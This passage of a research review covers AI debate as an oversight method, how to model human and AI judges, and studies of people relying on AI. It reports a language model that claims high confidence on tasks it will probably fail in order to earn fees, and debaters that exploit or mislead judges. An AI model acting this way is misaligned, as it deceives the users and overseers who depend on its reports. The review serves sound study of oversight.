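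The retrained judges had learned to accept the proposer's class nearly all the time. Because they were trained on true labels, they also learned to reject it when the revealed squares showed it was false. This was enough to keep the proposer mostly honest, whereas a judge that accepted everything would have let it name any class. Hiding which agent had revealed which square made little difference to these judges, so they weren't making much use of the debate's adversarial structure.

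Judges who couldn't see the named classes did better when they knew who had revealed what. In two-turn debates on the digits under one scoring rule, such a judge was right 92.3% of the time with that knowledge and 87.0% without it. But consultancy was ahead here too, at 95.8%.

It is uncertain how far these results extend to debates in words. The judge lacked evidence, whereas the theoretical case for debate concerns a judge who lacks the computing power to work through the evidence. As a crude substitute for arguments, the experimenters let the agents attach a one-bit signal to each square. Accuracy barely changed, and the agents mostly used the signals to repeat the class they had already named. Random evidence is also unusually informative in images, while a few random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about its plot.

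#### Where retraining went wrong

In one version of the experiment, the experimenters trained the judge to estimate whether the proposer's class was correct, rather than which class was correct. Although the judge's measured error fell steadily throughout training, ten of the thirteen judges trained this way ended with proposers that were correct only about 10% of the time, no better than chance with ten classes.

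The judge probably stopped using the squares. If the proposer names classes at random, a judge that always gives a 10% chance of being correct has an average logarithmic loss of about 0.33, compared with 0.69 for one that always says 50%. The judge has become better at its task, but every class now earns the proposer the same reward, so training no longer pushes the proposer to name the right one. This resembles the equilibrium in which a judge rejects everything a single system produces.

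Debaters can also stop revealing useful evidence. Under one scoring rule, the opponent named its class straight after the proposer, and both often chose the same one. Their scores then cancelled out regardless of which squares they revealed, so neither had a reason to choose informative squares. Judges who couldn't see the named classes were right only about 58% of the time on the digits, although the proposer in two-turn debates was right 94% of the time. Making the opponent wait until all the squares were visible before naming a class restored the incentive to choose informative ones.

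### Having an equilibrium and reaching it

In these failures, training settled on bad policies even though better ones were available. A proof that a good equilibrium exists doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

The speed of retraining can affect the outcome. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies a decision-maker and a population that repeatedly adapt to each other, and proves that, under certain conditions, the slower side becomes the leader. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers write whatever gets past it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers do best by choosing emails that will get through after the filter has reacted. In one common type of classifier, both sides prefer the outcome in which the population leads.

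Debaters who commit before the judge does may be less benign, since Anil and colleagues showed that a prover who anticipates the judge's reaction can prefer to send noise. A developer who retrains the judge very often could therefore lose the advantage of committing first. Ordinary training compares arguments scored by the same judge, so it wouldn't directly teach debaters to plan for the judge's next update. But a system that understood its own training might plan for it anyway.

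In the image experiment, the judge changed more slowly than the agents, which responded fully to each of its small adjustments. Its position seems similar to that of a judge who commits, except that it didn't plan ahead as a leader would. Each adjustment was based on the squares already on display, without accounting for the chance that a different policy would have made the agents reveal better ones.

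Learning can fail even when the judge is fixed and never makes a mistake. Lechner and colleagues give an example in which the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round. A proposer gives an answer and one of two arguments, and an opponent replies in support of "yes" or "no". The judge always gives the right answer if the proposer uses the sound argument, and otherwise sides with the opponent's reply. Neither debater knows the right answer or which argument is sound.

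The proposer tries a random combination of answer and argument and keeps it until it loses. If the opponent always disagrees, every combination loses except the right answer with the sound argument, and the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. But if the opponent always agrees, a proposer who starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument wins every round, so it never switches. This happens at least a quarter of the time.

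The usual objective for the opponent, minimising its worst-case losses, allows it to agree with the proposer, which seems perverse. In the worst case, the proposer is always right and has an unanswerable argument, so the opponent loses every round whatever it does, and all its strategies are equally good by this measure. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the losses that the opponent could have avoided, which solves the problem in this example. In another example, opposing debaters trained on the revised objective can still be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's rule are wrong at most once.

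*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), an AAAI symposium paper, tested whether training language models would lead to the behaviour that theory predicts for prover-estimator debate. The debates were about long reading passages, and a stronger AI model checked the final claim in place of a human. The estimator trained at every iteration to make its probabilities accurate, and the prover trained at every fifth iteration to earn more reward.

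The estimator did not become well calibrated, and the prover did not learn to make stable, honest arguments, although in theory both should have. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 0.6, and in a sample debate its probabilities stayed near 50% even though it could read the passage. The prover's smaller claims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support, and its average reward was mostly negative.

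Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives of debate don't reliably produce equilibria that models can learn. Their abstract also describes agents converging on strategies that exploit the estimator or convey no information. The evidence for that is thin, because the prover changed too little from its original state to show where the incentives would have led it. It received at most 20 updates in the main run of up to 100 iterations. The main models had only 1 billion parameters, the rewards were noisy, and larger models of 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better.

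One proposal is to calibrate the estimator on a clean set of claims first, then freeze it while the prover starts to learn. If the prover then increased its reward by making misleading arguments, the fault would be in the incentives or the estimator. If the prover still didn't change, the problem would be the training.

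## How to tell which model fits a given judge

A judge that a developer retrains every month follows a fixed rule between updates but adapts over a year. Whether to treat a judge as a rule or as a player depends on what would change its policy and how soon.

### A test based on changed consequences

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent, however well it fits. By the same reasoning, accuracy alone doesn't show that a judge is trying to be accurate.

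Kenton and colleagues make the test precise by pairing every variable in an influence diagram with a mechanism variable, which specifies how the original variable depends on its inputs. The mechanism behind a verdict is the judge's policy, and the mechanism behind a bonus is the payment rule. An arrow from the payment rule to the policy means that the judge would rule differently if the payment rule changed.

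The judge can adapt to a change only if they know about it, as with the university lottery in the hiring example. The experimenter therefore changes the payment rule for all future debates instead of secretly overturning a single verdict.

Suppose we want to know whether a judge chooses verdicts in order to earn a bonus. The test has three steps:

1. Change the payment rule, keep everything else the same (including the debaters' policies), and give the judge time to learn the new rule. The judge's policy should change.
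2. Cut any link from the bonus to other things, such as promotion, and repeat step 1. If the policy still changes, the judge values the bonus itself and not just what it leads to.
3. Make the bonus independent of the verdict, then change its size. The policy should now stay the same, because no verdict can affect the bonus.

If the judge behaves this way at every step, the verdict is a decision node and the bonus is a utility node. The third step is especially useful for AI judges, because a language model that reads about a bonus for rewarding concise arguments might start to favour them just because the prompt mentions them. It would then probably keep favouring them after the bonus stopped depending on its verdicts.

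### How the test can go wrong

The test can miss a real decision if the bonus is too small to matter, if the judge never learns about the change, or if the new payment rule also favours the old policy. It can also fail if the relevant debates never occur, so the experimenter has to include some checks even if the debaters would only make speeches.

The test can also give false positives. Kenton and colleagues' proof that their method recovers the correct diagram assumes, among other things, that every agent plays a best response after every change and always breaks ties the same way. Without the tie-breaking assumption, a judge who is indifferent between two speakers might drift from one habit to another during the experiment and appear to be responding to the payment rule. Repeating the experiment with the original rule restored would help distinguish drift from adaptation.

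The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer built from a blueprint. If the diagram includes the blueprint, the blueprint is the decision, made to produce correct readings. If the modeller leaves it out, the thermometer becomes the decision, because the designer would have built a different one if people measured temperature on another scale. A frozen judge can look like a decision for the same reason if its developer replaces it whenever its accuracy falls. The replacements do adapt the judge, but they serve the developer's goal.

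The method also has trouble with shared goals. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot receive the same reward, and the method assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It also assumes that agents don't choose their policies to influence other players' policies, but a judge that commits first is choosing its policy for that purpose. The method can therefore show that a judge responds to consequences, but not whether it would act as a leader.

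### Four judges

**A frozen model** doesn't respond to changes in the reward for its verdicts, because nothing updates it. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that for most systems trained by trial and error, the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally isn't. A frozen language model may still react to a description of consequences in its prompt, such as a warning that someone will check its verdict. But if the prompt otherwise stays the same, each transcript leads to each verdict with a fixed probability, which is all a chance node requires, even if the model's written reasoning refers to goals.

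**A reward model refitted each month** is fixed between updates, but the refitting process passes the test. If the people supplying the labels began to prefer short answers, next month's model would score short answers higher. The goal in the diagram is therefore agreement with the labels, which may be wrong.

Refitting can also create an incentive that the diagram doesn't show. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to reward a recommendation system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that the system gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. But if developers fit that model to past users' behaviour, its predictions depend on how recommendations change people's opinions, and so does the system's policy. Debaters could gain a similar incentive to influence people if developers refit the reward model on verdicts from people who have read the debaters' arguments.

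**A paid rater with instructions and bonuses** can probably adapt, since people usually change their behaviour when they know its consequences have changed. It is harder to tell what the rater is trying to achieve. A developer could test this by switching the bonus from rewarding agreement with other raters to rewarding agreement with known answers. If the verdicts change, the rater was at least partly pursuing the bonus. Unchanged verdicts could mean that the rater is following the instructions, was already trying to find the truth, or didn't notice the switch.

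**A user who will act on the answer** has a stake in whether it is right. For example, someone who learns that a plane ticket is non-refundable has more reason to check the dates. But checking takes effort, so a user's payoff depends on effort as well as accuracy. A user who ignores an answer may also never find out whether it was right. Users may therefore adapt slowly even when they care a lot about accuracy.

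The time span matters in all four cases. A rater may apply the same habits throughout a single debate but change them over a year as bonuses arrive. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a program that repeatedly picks an option and receives a reward. Its policy is fixed within each round, but its second-round policy depends on what it earned in the first. If the modeller merges the rounds into one diagram, the policy depends on how the rewards are generated, and the choice becomes a decision node.

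Which model fits depends on whether the judge changes over the period in which the debaters change. A judge that is updated monthly is fixed for debaters who train for two weeks between updates, but it adapts if they train for a year.

### A judge who responds to incentives with error

A judge can respond to incentives without always finding the best response. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, modelled players who are more likely to choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones. In the most common version, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(λ × expected utility). With two options, the probability of choosing the first is

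1 / (1 + exp(−λ(u₁ − u₂))),

where u₁ and u₂ are the expected utilities. The number λ measures precision. When λ is 0, the player tosses a coin, and as λ grows, the player approaches a best response. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, and doubling all the payoffs has the same effect as doubling λ. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player's beliefs also match how the others actually behave, errors included.

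There is good evidence that people behave roughly like this. In *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) describe experiments in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to take the larger share of a growing sum of money, which ends the game. Standard theory predicts that the first player will take the money immediately, but fewer than 10% do. When thousands of dollars are at stake, players take the money earlier, but most still pass at the first opportunity.

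In the speech-or-check example, suppose the judge sees a long speech from one debater and a check from the other, and hasn't caught the check as false. If the honest debater and the liar offer a check by mistake equally often, the check came from the honest debater with probability 0.71. A judge who earns 1 for a correct verdict expects 0.71 from choosing the check and 0.29 from choosing the speech. The difference is 0.43, so the judge chooses the check with probability 0.61 when λ is 1 and 0.89 when λ is 5.

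A fixed rule could also choose the check with probability 0.61, but the two judges would respond differently to a change in who offers checks:

| Who offers checks | Chance an uncaught check is honest | Fixed rule | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the honest debater | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Both, equally often | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| The liar, 2.5 times as often | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
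| Only the liar | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

The last three columns show how often the judge chooses the check.

The difference affects the equilibrium. Suppose only the judge makes errors, and only in this choice. Against the fixed rule, the honest debater does slightly better by offering a check, the liar does better by making a speech, and the judge is right 61% of the time. The debaters behave the same way against a judge with λ = 1. But because every check comes from the honest debater, this judge chooses the check 73% of the time and is therefore right 73% of the time.

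A perfectly rational judge can't be in this equilibrium, because it would never choose the speech. The less precise judge still chooses it 27% of the time, so the liar does better with a speech than with a check, which would win 20% of the time. When λ is 5, speeches win too rarely, so the liar switches to a check. If slips are equally common, both debaters then offer checks and accuracy is 80%.

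It is less plausible that the two debaters slip equally often if they also follow the quantal rule. Against a judge who always favours speeches, choosing a check by mistake lowers the honest debater's payoff by 0.2 more than the liar's. When slips are rare, the liar therefore makes them about exp(0.2λ) times as often as the honest debater, where λ is now the debaters' precision. This ratio passes 2.5 once λ exceeds about 4.6, and the judge is then right to favour speeches. More precise debaters can thus make the bad equilibrium more stable. McKelvey and Palfrey show that in almost all games, their model selects a single Nash equilibrium as the errors shrink to zero. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) extends the approach to games in which players move in sequence.

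Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, object that the general form of quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour, because it allows a different kind of error for each option. Goeree and colleagues reply that researchers normally assume the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. Under that assumption, a player must choose the better of two options at least half the time.

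That restriction is useful for diagnosing judges, because quantal response describes careless judges better than biased ones. If debaters slip equally often and a judge picks the speech 80% of the time, no value of λ can explain it. The judge must have mistaken beliefs, a goal other than accuracy, or a bias that doesn't respond to incentives.

### Two models of people who rely on AI

Two 2026 papers model a person deciding whether to rely on an AI system. One treats the person as a rational player and the other as someone who follows a procedure imperfectly.

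In *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), a user can do a task alone, which always works but takes effort, or pay a smaller fee to delegate it to an AI that may fail. The AI knows whether its chance of success is high or low and reports one or the other. Some AIs always report honestly, while others want to maximise their fees, and the user doesn't know which kind this one is. The user delegates if the expected chance of success is greater than

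1 − (effort − fee) / value of success.

If success is worth 10, the effort costs 4 and the fee is 1, the threshold is 0.7. The user updates beliefs perfectly after each task but ignores the future when choosing. The user sees how the AI performs only after delegating.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by every AI isn't an equilibrium when there are two tasks. If the user believed every report, they would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so a fee-seeking AI could claim confidence on hard tasks without hurting its reputation.

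This result doesn't depend on the user being strategic. Someone who always delegated after a confident report would be even easier to exploit, because the AI's reputation wouldn't matter. The limit on bluffing does require a strategic user. If the AI could lose the user's trust after one failure and cares enough about the second fee, it bluffs on only some of the hard tasks. In some equilibria, the AI also sometimes claims low confidence on easy tasks, but only if the user thinks that most AIs are dishonest and treats a report of low confidence as a better sign than a confident one.

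The researchers also put a language model in the AI's role and told it its chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it was likely to fail. Where the theory predicts that it should always bluff, it bluffed 72% of the time. One reason it didn't bluff more often was that it expected the user to delegate after a confident report with a probability of only 0.68, when the simulated user, which was perfectly rational, would always have delegated. The model's estimate might be reasonable for a human user.

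Being strategic would spare the user only part of the loss that comes from trusting the model. Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who took the language model's reports at face value would lose 68% of what an honest AI would have added. About 71% of that loss would remain even if the user knew how the model reported and made the best possible use of its reports, because the reports no longer contain the information the user needs. This comparison holds the model's behaviour fixed, so it doesn't show how the model would respond to a more sceptical user. A sophisticated user with mistaken beliefs about the AIs can also do worse than a trusting one. This happens when every AI is strategic but more than 73% of them are highly capable, because the sophisticated user turns down too much good help.

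*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the person a procedure instead of a goal. The person asks an AI to support a claim and checks selected details. They accept the claim once enough checks pass, and reject it if any check fails or they run out of rounds.

Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c the lowest probability that the person does the check correctly. A false claim then passes each round with probability at most

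1 − c(1 − q).

For example, if q is 0.5 and c is 0.9, this is 0.55. Requiring a claim to pass six checks lowers the chance of accepting a false one to 0.55⁶, or about 3%, whatever the AI says. But if one mistaken check can get a true claim rejected, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, even when the AI always answers well.

Some tasks need far more checks. To verify that a conference schedule satisfies 100 requirements, a person could check one at random in each round. If only one requirement fails, each check has a 1% chance of selecting it. If c is 0.9, the person would need 332 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule down to 5%.

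This guarantee requires the person to keep checking carefully, but not to be rational or to know the AI's strategy. Zhang and colleagues model how reliability depends on effort, expertise and the difficulty of each check, but they assign the effort in advance. A user like the one in *The Confidence Game* would weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and might stop checking after a run of good answers. The AI could then exploit that trust, as in the audit game without commitment. The bound on c must also hold when the AI words true statements in ways that make them harder to check.

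Neither study included human participants. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with a language model as the checker, although the model didn't follow their procedure. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of a stronger model's false initial answers without revision, compared with 67% of the true ones. On the harder questions of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted false answers slightly more often than true ones (32% versus 25%). An error rate measured on one set of questions may therefore not hold on another.

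### Choosing between the models

The fixed model is the natural choice for a training run with a frozen judge. It matches what happens in training, needs no assumption about the judge's goal, and makes predictions that experimenters can test by measuring verdicts. Kovařík and Carey's preference for treating the judge as a parameter makes sense here. The main risk is relying on error rates measured on ordinary debates.

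A strategic model is better suited to a judge who learns from experience, but it can assume too much, since few people could work out what every argument implies about who would make it. Hammond and colleagues relax the rationality assumption by allowing other kinds of players in their diagrams, such as one who accepts any policy within a small margin of the best. The modeller still has to specify a goal for the judge.

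Assuming the wrong goal for the judge can reverse the prediction. In the speech-or-check example, a judge who wants to be accurate abandons its bias towards speeches if both debaters slip into checks equally often. But a rater whose bonus depends on agreeing with a second rater should favour speeches if the second rater does, however often the honest debater offers a check. The bias persists in that case because the raters respond to their incentives.

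One way to use both models is to treat the judge as fixed, work out how the debaters will behave, and then calculate how much the judge could gain by changing its policy. A judge that picks a speech over an uncaught check 30% of the time could gain a lot, so it is unlikely to keep that policy for long if it cares about accuracy and sees the results. The fixed model is then a poor guide to a year of training. A judge that picks the speech 80% of the time gains nothing by changing its policy while the debaters keep theirs, so the fixed model could remain a good guide for a long time, even if the judge is a person trying to get the answer right.
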